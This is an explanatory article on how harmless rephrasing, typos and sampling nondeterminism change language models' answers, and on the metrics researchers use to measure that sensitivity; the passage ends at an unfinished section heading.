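# How harmless rephrasing changes the answers of language models, and what this means for trust

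## Harmless rephrasing and how a language model reads it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People put questions to such models in their own words, and two people with the same question rarely choose the same ones. Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's answers change when only the wording, spelling, layout or tone of a question changes. Here is one everyday question in five versions:

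- Plain: Which of these foods has the most protein: lentils, rice or apples?
- With a typo: Which of these foods has the most protien: lentils, rice or apples?
- With a synonym: Which of these foods contains the most protein: lentils, rice or apples?
- Politely: Could you please tell me which of these foods has the most protein: lentils, rice or apples?
- With another layout: Which of these foods has the most protein? (A) lentils (B) rice (C) apples

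A user expects to read "lentils" five times, and on a question this easy, a current model will very probably give that answer each time. On harder questions, the answer changes often enough to matter. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta, that typos and stray spaces lowered accuracy even in large commercial models.

### From the question to the answer

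The prompt is the full text that a model receives. It includes the user's question and any instructions the service's operator adds, usually out of the user's sight. These additions can include the current date. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Dating the Model* that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 can name the current date even though the user never typed it. The same question typed on consecutive days may therefore result in different prompts.

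A component called the tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. A common word like "protein" is often a single token. The misspelling "protien" is rare, so a tokenizer will typically break it into fragments, and the model then receives several unrelated numbers instead of one. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traces part of the damage from typos to this step, because a small edit moves the token boundaries and so changes the rest of the computation.

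From the sequence of tokens the model calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible, and "lentils" has a logit of 4, "rice" 3 and "apples" 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. At 0.5, the probabilities are about 88% for "lentils" and 12% for "rice". At 0, the program always picks the token with the highest logit. Temperature therefore controls how much randomness enters after the model has calculated the logits. Rewording the prompt changes the logits themselves, so it can still change the answer at a temperature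 of 0.

The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one until the answer is complete. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so small differences can grow. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw this when they asked Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to reason step by step through MMLU. (MMLU is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to score and compare models. It is multiple-choice and covers dozens of school and university subjects.) The reasoning made the model more sensitive to the date in the prompt, although they had hoped it would do the opposite. The date changed the first few tokens of the reasoning, and the later steps followed from those.

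Many current models give users little control over reasoning or temperature. Reasoning before the answer is always on in Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort settings from low to max, with none for switching reasoning off. The temperature control is disappearing too. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), a software engineering paper, notes that GPT-5 does not let users set it. When a developer tried 0.1 on a smaller GPT-5 model, an error message said that only the default of 1 was available, according to the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, says the sampling settings were removed from Claude Opus 4.7.

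### Why instruction tuning was expected to help

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further to answer. Developers collect many tasks written as instructions, pair them with good answers, and adjust the model until it produces answers of that kind. The collection includes similar tasks in different words, and the right answer does not depend on the wording. It was therefore reasonable to expect a model trained this way to recognize the task and ignore the phrasing.

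In 2024 Sun, Shaib and Wallace tested that expectation with instructions paraphrased by hand. According to Romanou and colleagues' summary, performance fell consistently on the paraphrased instructions, both on MMLU and on a second benchmark.

Tuning may even add to a model's sensitivity to wording. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest this happens because developers keep the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the top, fixed throughout tuning, so any other version is unfamiliar to the model. When they wrote the system prompt in six different ways, Llama 3.1's accuracy on MMLU varied about as much as it had across the dates of a whole year. This result fits their explanation, but it would also fit a model that is sensitive to wording for some other reason. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training runs with and without a varied system prompt.

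### Which changes count as harmless

Harmless rephrasing is a change in wording, spelling, layout or tone that is not meant to mislead and does not change the correct answer. Researchers have defined the second condition precisely in two ways.

Romanou and colleagues judge a change by the task: it passes if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They accept that the model may split the two versions into completely different tokens, because the person asking doesn't know or care about that and wants the same output. Kostić and colleagues instead compare what the sentences mean. Their changes are meant to be truth-conditionally equivalent, which means that the old and new sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances. For example, "Maslow proposed the idea" and "the idea was proposed by Maslow" meet this standard.

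The two criteria can give different results on ordinary examples, several of which appear in Wahle's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*. "Can you pass the salt?" is formally a question and "Please pass me the salt" a request, but both ask for the salt, and neither is true or false in the usual sense. A test of truth is hard to apply to changes in politeness or layout, whereas a test of answers handles both. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are not equivalent by the test of truth, because the second is true of many dogs that are not chihuahuas. Under the answer-based criterion, whether replacing the first with the second is harmless depends on the question. It is harmless if the owner wants to know whether vets open on Sundays, but harmful if the owner wants to know how much medicine to give, because it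 removes the only clue to the dog's weight.

For everyday use the answer-based criterion is better, because it covers everything a user might vary and focuses on the answer, which is what the user wants. However, it requires a known correct answer, which benchmarks have and requests for advice often lack. Reworded questions also have to be checked to make sure they meet the criterion. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the original and altered questions still had the same answer in 2,400 pairs, taken from the four kinds of edit most likely to do damage. It found five failures. Three human experts annotated a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. Failures could occur when an edit split up the words "greater than", which broke the logic of the question, or deleted "of" or "to", which left the relation between two quantities unclear.

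Kostić and colleagues describe no comparable human check, and one of their examples shows why it would have been useful. The original item asks which approach expresses Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". A language model told to swap in synonyms but leave technical terms alone changed this to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed "Expectancy-value", the name of a different theory of motivation, to "Anticipation-benefit". "Ladder of necessities" is still the correct answer, and a student could probably work it out. But the original tests whether someone knows the name of a theory, and that name no longer appears in the new version. Some of the accuracy that models lose after synonym swaps like these is therefore likely due to a change in what the question tests.

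*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that all versions of a prompt share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. The lettered version of the protein question could fail this condition because the answer "A" is correct but in a different format, and a program that searches for the word "lentils" would mark it wrong.

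Hesitation is one of the cases that stay difficult under any criterion. "Sorry if this is a silly question" shows the writer's nerves but adds no information about the problem. "I think I took two tablets" reports real doubt about the dose, so a pharmacist would be right to answer it more cautiously than "I took two tablets".

Legal vocabulary causes trouble for another reason, which is that a word's legal meaning can differ from its everyday one. In casual speech a burglar "robs" an empty house, but in English and American law robbery involves force or the threat of force against a person, and burglary doesn't have to. The answer to a question about the penalty for robbing an empty house therefore depends on whether the model takes "rob" in its everyday or its legal sense. Replacing "rob" with "burgle" is harmless only if the person asking meant the everyday sense.

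Some questions are ambiguous before anyone rephrases them. Wahle notes that "club" and "nightclub" mean the same only if the speaker had a nightclub in mind. A model that gives different advice on what to wear to each has not necessarily made a mistake. Prompts used in research are often vague in a milder way. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares bare prompts with prompts that spell out the task, and finds that the bare ones show more variation in performance and lower logits for the relevant tokens. It concludes that a significant part of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from prompts that gave too little instruction. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found something similar in prompts for applications. Models guessed an unstated requirement correctly in 41.1% of cases, but prompts with such gaps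 were twice as likely to get worse when the model or wording changed. Stating every requirement did not reliably fix this, partly because requirements can conflict.

Two phrasings can be more or less similar in meaning, and Wahle points out that people disagree about borderline pairs. A study of prompt sensitivity is most convincing when it uses only edits that nearly everyone would agree preserve the meaning, such as swapping two letters in a word that remains easy to recognise.

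### Attacks, objections and repeated runs

An attacker may make exactly the same edits as a hurried user. But an attacker who wants forbidden instructions or a wrong answer can try thousands of variants and keep the one that works, while an ordinary user writes one version and is not trying to make the model fail. The success rate of an attack is therefore a poor guide to how often innocent rewording changes an answer. Some tests fall between attacks and ordinary use. For example, Brittlebench's default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. Nobody selects those typos to fool the model, but few people type that badly.

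A user who replies "Are you sure? I think it's rice" is disputing the model's answer, not rephrasing the question. The prompt now includes the model's first answer and an objection to it, and the model may be right to reconsider given this new content. If it changes its answer, that shows how it handles disagreement. Tests of harmless rephrasing instead compare separate conversations, each of which begins with a different version of the question.

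Run-to-run variation is the hardest of these to separate from an effect of wording, because both make the answer change. It occurs when a model answers exactly the same prompt differently. At temperatures above 0, the random draw is enough to cause it. At 0 the output should in theory never change, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), but in practice it does. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

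The cause is that the server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally makes a different token the most probable. When the researchers replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical differences barely affect tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but considerably affect those between about 0.2 and 0.8.

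Someone who asks two versions of a question once each and gets different answers cannot tell whether the difference comes from the wording or from random variation between runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in output on creative writing tasks to repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt. The remedy is to measure both, as *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does by asking each question ten times in one wording with different random seeds, and then in 30 wordings at temperature 0. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat their figure for the effect of wording as an upper limit.

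Answers may also vary because the model behind a service has changed without notice, a possibility raised in *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend. The hidden date is another possible cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 twice a day for a week in December 2025, at temperature 0 and with reasoning switched off. The two runs on any one day always gave identical scores. Between days, the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moved by as much as 4 percentage points, although the researchers had typed the same text every time.

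## Measuring how much wording changes the answers

To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers put the same questions to a model in several wordings and mark every answer as right (1) or wrong (0). Here is a small invented example with four questions and four wordings:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
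| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Rewording changes the answers to questions 2 and 3 but not to questions 1 and 4. There are many ways to summarize such a table as a single number, and for this table the results range from perfect stability to a changed answer on half the questions.

### Accuracy under each wording

The simplest measures use only the bottom row. The spread is the accuracy under the best wording minus the accuracy under the worst, here 0 percentage points. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, credit it to Sclar and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 to compare prompt layouts. The standard deviation uses every wording and not just the two extremes. If $a_v$ is the accuracy under wording $v$, $\bar a$ the average accuracy and $V$ the number of wordings, it is

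$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}(a_v-\bar a)^2}$$

This is also 0 in the example.

The spread tends to grow as researchers add wordings, because each new one may score higher or lower than all the others. A spread over 50 wordings is therefore not comparable with a spread over five. Random variation between runs also adds to the spread. Suppose a model's score on one unchanged prompt varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten runs will differ by about 6 points on average, so a 6-point spread over ten wordings would be no evidence that wording matters.

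Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a prompt robustness ratio for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over several steps with tools. It compares accuracy on the rephrased prompts with accuracy on the originals:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{rephrased}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\,1\right)$$

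With wording A as the original, the ratio in the example is 50% divided by 50%, or 1, the highest possible score. Because the ratio is capped at 1, a model that improves from 50% to 60% on the rephrased prompts also gets 1, although its answers changed. The ratio also depends on the original score. A 10-point fall gives 0.89 if the model drops from 90% to 80%, but 0.5 if it drops from 20% to 10%.

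All three measures miss the flips in the table because the loss on question 2 cancels the gain on question 3. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with a model that looks steady across a whole dataset even though its answers to individual questions change between templates. Cancellation does little harm on a leaderboard, which publishes only averages, but someone with a single question can't learn from a steady average whether rewording that question would change the answer.

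### Comparing the answers to each question

The flip rate is the share of questions that the model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. In the example it is 50%. This is the easiest measure to explain, but like the spread, it rises with the number of wordings. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time regardless of phrasing, two attempts will give one right and one wrong answer 32% of the time, and ten attempts will include both right and wrong answers 89% of the time. The flip rate also counts a question the model gets wrong under one of ten wordings the same as a question it gets wrong under five.

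PromptSensiScore (PSS), the measure that Zhuo and colleagues propose, avoids both problems by comparing wordings two at a time. If $Y_{ij}$ is the mark for question $i$ under wording $j$, and there are $N$ questions, then

$$S_i=\frac{\sum_{j<k}|Y_{ij}-Y_{ik}|}{V(V-1)/2},\qquad \text{PSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

Four wordings make six pairs. On question 2, four of the six pairs disagree, so $S_2$ is 0.67. Question 3 has the same value and the other two questions have 0, so the average, the PSS, is 0.33. This means that two different wordings picked at random will disagree on a third of the questions on average. Zhuo and colleagues consider a model highly robust when its PSS is below 0.1, though they add that some uses, such as help with coding, may need more robustness. For open-ended tasks, they replace the marks with grades between 0 and 1 from a strong language model, so any inconsistency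 in the grading also affects the score.

A model that gets every question wrong under every wording has a PSS of 0, the same as a model that gets every question right, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) combines the two by taking the lowest score for each question under any wording, then averaging those scores. In the example, the lowest scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 25%, although no single wording scores below 50%. Averaging the highest scores instead gives 75%. In the paper's own test, a version of GPT-4 compared each model's answers with its own and estimated the probability that the model's answer was better. Llama 2 70B scored 32% on the original requests. Across those requests and ten paraphrases of each, it averaged 29%, with a worst case of 9% and a best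 case of 55%.

The worst-case score is useful to anyone who needs a guarantee, but no user would choose the worst phrasing every time. The score can fall but never rise as researchers add wordings, and a single unlucky run can lower it. Researchers also have to find the worst phrasing separately for each model. When Cao and colleagues compared seven models, almost no paraphrase was the worst for all of them.

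### Measures that do not need the correct answer

The measures so far score answers only as right or wrong, so they treat all wrong answers as the same. On question 4, the model might give the same wrong answer four times or four different wrong answers. Chatterjee and colleagues object that accuracy is the same in both cases, even though only a model that repeats its answer is steady.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, offer two measures for tasks in which a model sorts text into fixed categories. They had seen GPT-3.5 put a question into a different category after someone added an article to a category's description, a change most programmers would never suspect. Their sensitivity score starts from $\bar p(c)$, the average probability that the model gives category $c$ over all wordings, and calculates the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly probability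 is distributed:

$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bar p(c)\ln\bar p(c)$$

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of categories, $C$, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the four questions in the example are statements to label true or false, and all four are true. The model labels the first statement true every time and the fourth false every time, so both have a sensitivity of 0. It labels the second and third true half the time, so both have a sensitivity of 1. The average sensitivity is 0.5.

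A developer doesn't need to know the right answers to calculate sensitivity, so it can be measured on unlabelled text from a real application. However, a model with low sensitivity can still be consistently wrong. With the plainest prompt, Llama 3 had a sensitivity of only 0.043 on a set of texts in seven categories, but its F1 score, a measure of correct classification that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.627.

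The definition itself has a second weakness. A model that gives both labels a probability of 50% under every wording gets a sensitivity of 1, even though the wording has no effect. Errica and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 0, where each wording normally produces a single label, so their results are largely unaffected.

Their other measure, consistency, compares two examples $x$ and $x'$ from the same category:

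$$C(x,x') = 1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|\bar p_x(c)-\bar p_{x'}(c)\right|$$

Consistency is 1 when the averaged predictions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Its average over all pairs in the example, including each question paired with itself, is 0.625. Errica and colleagues suggest that high consistency in a sensitive model means the rephrasings cause similar mistakes throughout a category, so a better prompt may help. In the example, however, no prompt would fix both question 2 and question 3. Their consistency is 1 because each is labelled true half the time, but each of the four prompts gets one right and the other wrong.

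POSIX, the index from Chatterjee and colleagues, works with probabilities and applies to free text as well as categories. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be $N$ wordings of one question and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ the model's answers to them. The index measures how much the probability of each answer changes when another wording replaces the one that produced it:

$$d_{ij}=\frac{\left|\ln P(y_j\mid x_i)-\ln P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j},\qquad \psi=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j} d_{ij}}{N(N-1)}$$

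Here $L_j$ is the number of tokens in answer $y_j$, and dividing by it stops long answers from dominating. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all questions. Suppose two wordings of the protein question both produce the one-token answer "lentils", with a probability of 72% under the first and 60% under the second. The two logarithms differ by 0.18, so $\psi$ is 0.18 although the user sees the same answer both times. The index can therefore detect a shift too small to change the answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, also use log probabilities, but compare only those of the correct answer across wordings. They derive an upper limit for the change and find that this limit correlates strongly with PSS.

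POSIX counts changes in probability that leave the answer intact, which may not matter to a user, and it doesn't measure whether answers are correct. It also counts harmless variation in style. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that two answers can mean the same thing in very different words, and that their probabilities may then differ greatly between prompts. Calculating POSIX requires the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of wordings.

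### Dividing up the variance

Some questions are simply hard, and a model fails them however they are phrased. To separate difficulty from wording, Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of the marks into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{questions}}\big(\text{mean mark}\big)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Mean}_{\text{questions}}\big(\text{variance across wordings}\big)}_{\text{wording}}$$

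In the example, half of the sixteen marks are 1, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The question means are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is 0.125. The variance of the marks is 0 within questions 1 and 4 and 0.25 within questions 2 and 3, so the average within-question variance is 0.125. The two parts add up to the total of 0.25. The brittleness score is the within-question variance's share of the total, which is 50% here.

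For marks of 0 and 1, the second part contains the same information as PSS on another scale. Multiplying it by $2V/(V-1)$, or 8/3 for four wordings, turns 0.125 into 0.33. The brittleness score adds a comparison with difficulty, which can mislead when a model is very accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under the same four wordings, always gets 98 of them right, and behaves on the other two as it does on question 2. Its accuracy is 99%, the total variance is 0.0099 and the part within questions is 0.005, which gives a brittleness score of 51%. Wording affects 2% of this model's questions and 50% of the questions in the first example, but the two scores are almost equal. The score should therefore appear with the variance within questions or the flip rate.

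When Romanou and colleagues combine several benchmarks, they add up the variances before dividing. Marks vary more on a benchmark where the model is right about half the time than on one where it is nearly always right, so the first benchmark counts for more.

Published variance shares can look contradictory. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* attributes 2.7% to all terms involving wording, also on MMLU. The edits differ, since Brittlebench includes heavy typos, whereas the four prompts behind the smaller figure scored between 83.9% and 85.3%. But the two figures also describe different quantities. Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single marks, while the smaller figure is a share of the uncertainty in the average score.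 Leaving out the terms for the choice of model and temperature, that uncertainty is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}\times\text{wording}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

for $N$ questions, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs of each. The second term covers wordings that are better or worse overall, and the third covers wordings that suit some questions and not others. In the four-question example the second is 0 and all the flips belong to the third. With thousands of questions the third term almost vanishes from the average, so a benchmark score can be quite stable while many individual answers are not.

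The formula also shows that if one wording is worse overall, researchers can reduce its effect only by using more wordings, not by adding questions to the benchmark.

### Separating wording from run-to-run variation

The model answered question 2 correctly under wordings A and B and incorrectly under C and D. Perhaps C and D confuse it. Or perhaps it is guessing, with a 50% chance of being right under any wording, in which case four attempts will include both right and wrong answers seven times out of eight. Running each wording ten times, instead of once, would help distinguish these explanations. If C and D confuse the model, we would expect 10, 10, 0 and 0 right answers. If it is guessing, we would expect about five for each wording.

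Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the true chance of a right answer is 80%, 70%, 30% and 20% under the four wordings. The variance between those rates is 0.065, and the average variance between runs of the same wording is 0.185. A researcher who runs each wording once will find, on average, a variance of about 0.20 between the four answers and attribute all of it to the wording, although the true variance due to wording is only about a third of that. Averaging ten runs of each wording before comparing them reduces the excess from 0.139 to 0.014.

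This is why a decomposition from single runs gives only an upper bound on the effect of wording. In an appendix, Romanou and colleagues write out the full decomposition, with parts for difficulty, wording and variation between runs. With one run per prompt, they cannot estimate the variation between runs, so it is counted as part of the wording effect. If repeated runs always agreed, that variation would be 0 and the bound would be exact. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, which should keep the variation small. GPT-5 has no temperature setting, so its bound is probably looser.

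On some tasks, chance affects the output much more than the prompt does. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* found that the prompt explained 4% of the variance in how many ideas a model produced, while repeated runs explained 34%. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt explained 36% and repeated runs 11%. A researcher who drew one sample per prompt would therefore have learned something about the prompt's effect on originality but very little about its effect on the number of ideas.

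*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* calculates one standard deviation from its ten repeats of each question and another from its 30 wordings, which combine three tones with ten descriptions of a persona:

$$\sigma_{\text{seed}}=\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{10}),\qquad \sigma_{\text{prompt}}=\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{30})$$

If answers vary no more across wordings than across repeats of the same wording, there is little reason to blame the wording. The study leaves $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, the spread across repeats, undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers, because a model that refuses every time would otherwise seem perfectly stable. This design needs few runs, but it repeats only one wording, so it would miss that the model is much less certain under another. Repeating every wording takes more runs but avoids that problem.

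### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but not the rounding described earlier, so repeats are still needed. With rounding, the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with the large number, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240.

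The order depends on the batch size, and so on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. Many engineers believed that the order varied because a graphics chip has many cores that work at once and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines showed that this is not the main reason. When He and colleagues there repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last bit. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the chips also contribute, and that the problem is especially pronounced in models that reason before they answer.

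The order of requests therefore matters in an experiment. If all the runs of wording A are sent at noon and all those of wording B at midnight, server load may differ between the two groups, and the date in a hidden system prompt may have changed. Sending all the requests in random order spreads such influences evenly across the wordings.

Temperature 0 can also exaggerate the effect of wording. If the right answer, "lentils", has a probability of 51% and "rice" has 49%, and a new wording reverses the two, the answer at temperature 0 changes from always lentils to always rice, while at temperature 1 the share of right answers falls by only 2 points. A sensible test therefore uses and reports the temperature at which people will use the model.

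### More questions, wordings or repeats

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between adding questions, wordings or repeats. For the average score on MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends adding questions first, then wordings once the questions run out. Asking every question three times in one wording produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as this plan did. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that averaging over repeats can make a comparison far more precise.

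The two recommendations fit different purposes. The first is for estimating a single accuracy, where the chance selection of questions matters most. Wang compares two models on the same questions, so much of the effect of question difficulty cancels out. The remaining variation is largely between runs, and repeats reduce it. In Wang's example, two models score near 50% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. A comparison that ignores the pairing needs a difference of 11 points to be statistically significant, while 2 to 4 points are enough with pairing and averaging. The same reasoning applies to one model under two wordings, so a study of prompt sensitivity should compare the wordings question by question and include repeats.

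### Producing and checking the rephrasings

All of these measures depend on which wordings the researchers try. Ideally, they would draw them from everything that real users might type, but Errica and colleagues note that nobody knows that distribution. Researchers instead use a sample that they write by hand, generate with a simple program or request from a language model.

Zhuo and colleagues wrote twelve prompt templates by hand for their tests with known answers. They wrote three in each of four styles, such as giving the model a role or adding emotional encouragement. Handwritten prompts are easy to control, but twelve is a small number, and their wording reflects the habits of a few researchers.

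Programs are better suited to adding typos. Chatterjee and colleagues pick one, two, four or eight tokens in a question and insert a letter, drop one, swap two neighbouring letters or replace a letter with one from an adjacent key. They took these types of error from a study of how 11- and 15-year-olds spell. They make five random versions at each of the four levels, which gives 20 misspelled prompts per question. A typo could alter something essential, so Romanou and colleagues prevent their program from changing equations and other mathematical expressions.

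Most researchers now use a language model to write paraphrases. Errica and colleagues asked models to vary the length of an instruction or add unnecessary words while keeping its meaning. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, then reviewed and corrected every one by hand. Turning one of these paraphrases into another took word changes equal to about 72% of the prompt's average length.

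Researchers usually check that a rephrased request keeps its meaning by combining automatic scores with human judgement. Zhuo and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4 to rewrite requests and corrected the results by hand. The rewrites then scored between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity, and between 0.88 and 0.92 with human raters. Automatic similarity alone is weak evidence that two requests mean the same thing. "Which of these foods has the most protein" and "Which of these foods has the least protein" differ by one word and would probably score as very similar, but they have different answers.

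Romanou and colleagues had three experts grade paraphrases written by GPT-4o from 1 to 5. About 98% of the grades were 4 or 5. Raters who approve everything would also give high grades, so the researchers mixed in deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample. Agreement among the experts remained high. GPT-4o also graded the paraphrases and matched the experts' rounded average 83% of the time, but the human grades are stronger evidence because GPT-4o was grading its own writing.

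Correct paraphrases can still be a biased sample of how people write. Romanou and colleagues found model-written paraphrases less harmful than typos for most models, and they give two possible reasons. Models may cope better with new wording than with misspelled words, or the paraphrasing model may have made the questions easier by replacing unusual phrasing with the standard language that models handle best. If the second explanation is right, these tests underestimate how much the answers vary for real users. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the question, as with the "Ladder of necessities", raises the estimate instead.

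The paraphrasing model can also affect which questions remain in the test. When Chatterjee and colleagues sent MMLU questions to GPT-3.5, quite a few were flagged as violent or biased, mostly in the section on moral scenarios, and the researchers removed these questions. Their results therefore exclude some of MMLU's most sensitive material. Comparing paraphrases of the same questions by several models and by people would show how much the results depend on who or what writes the paraphrases.

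## Why the same meaning can produce a different answer

A rewording changes a model's answer only if it moves the logits far enough to put another answer in front. Suppose the model is choosing between just two answers, "lentils" and "rice", and the logit of "lentils" is higher by a lead of $m$. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "lentils" is then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

With a lead of 0.3 over "rice", the probability of "lentils" is 0.57. A rewording that shifts the lead by 0.5 towards "rice" lowers that probability to 0.45, so "rice" becomes the favoured answer. With a lead of 4, the same shift lowers the probability of "lentils" only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the user sees no difference.

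Suppose that rewording a question shifts the lead by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 27% of rewordings will then flip an answer with a lead of 0.3, about 2% will flip one with a lead of 1, and practically none will flip one with a lead of 4. Flips should therefore be concentrated on questions where the model is unsure. They should turn some wrong answers into correct ones, as well as the reverse. A wrong answer with a large lead should be as stable as a correct answer with the same lead. If a model reasons before it answers, the same arithmetic applies to every token it writes.

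### Evidence that confident answers are steadier

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested the first prediction on French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typos. For each of six open models, they took the questions that the model had answered correctly in clean French and split them into four equal groups by the gap in probability between the top two answers. If the gap made no difference, each group would contain about 25% of the answers that went from right to wrong. The group with the smallest gaps contained 83 to 97% of these answers in five of the models, and 63 to 73% in the smallest model, Google's Gemma-3-4B.

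Most edits barely changed the correct answer's lead. On a logarithmic scale similar to that of logits, the lead fell by only 0.06 to 0.22 on average, depending on the model and the number of edits. Among answers that went from right to wrong, the average drop was between 0.8 and 3.8. Looking only at flipped answers favors larger drops, but the contrast suggests that a typical flip needs both a small initial lead and an unusually large drop. The heavier edits changed 5.3% of Gemma-3-4B's answers from right to wrong, but also changed 4.0% from wrong to right.

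*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports similar evidence from models that answer questions about medical images. It uses the entropy of a single answer, or how widely the model spreads its probability across possible answers, to predict whether paraphrasing the question will flip that answer. The AUC was 0.823, which means that a randomly chosen answer that flips has higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result hardly changed when the researchers excluded paraphrases that altered the clinical meaning.

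A model's confidence can also change when its answer does not. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for the kinetic energy of a moving object and included the laboratory's irrelevant floor area. The model gave the correct 36 joules whether the floor measured 10 or 80 square metres, but the probability of that answer was almost three times as high with the smaller floor. Changing an irrelevant number is not quite rephrasing, but the researchers also restated quantities in equivalent units, such as 0.2 kilowatts for 200 watts. This substantially lowered the model's confidence in all five such problems they scored, though five are too few to establish a general rate.

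### How far apart two prompts end up inside a model

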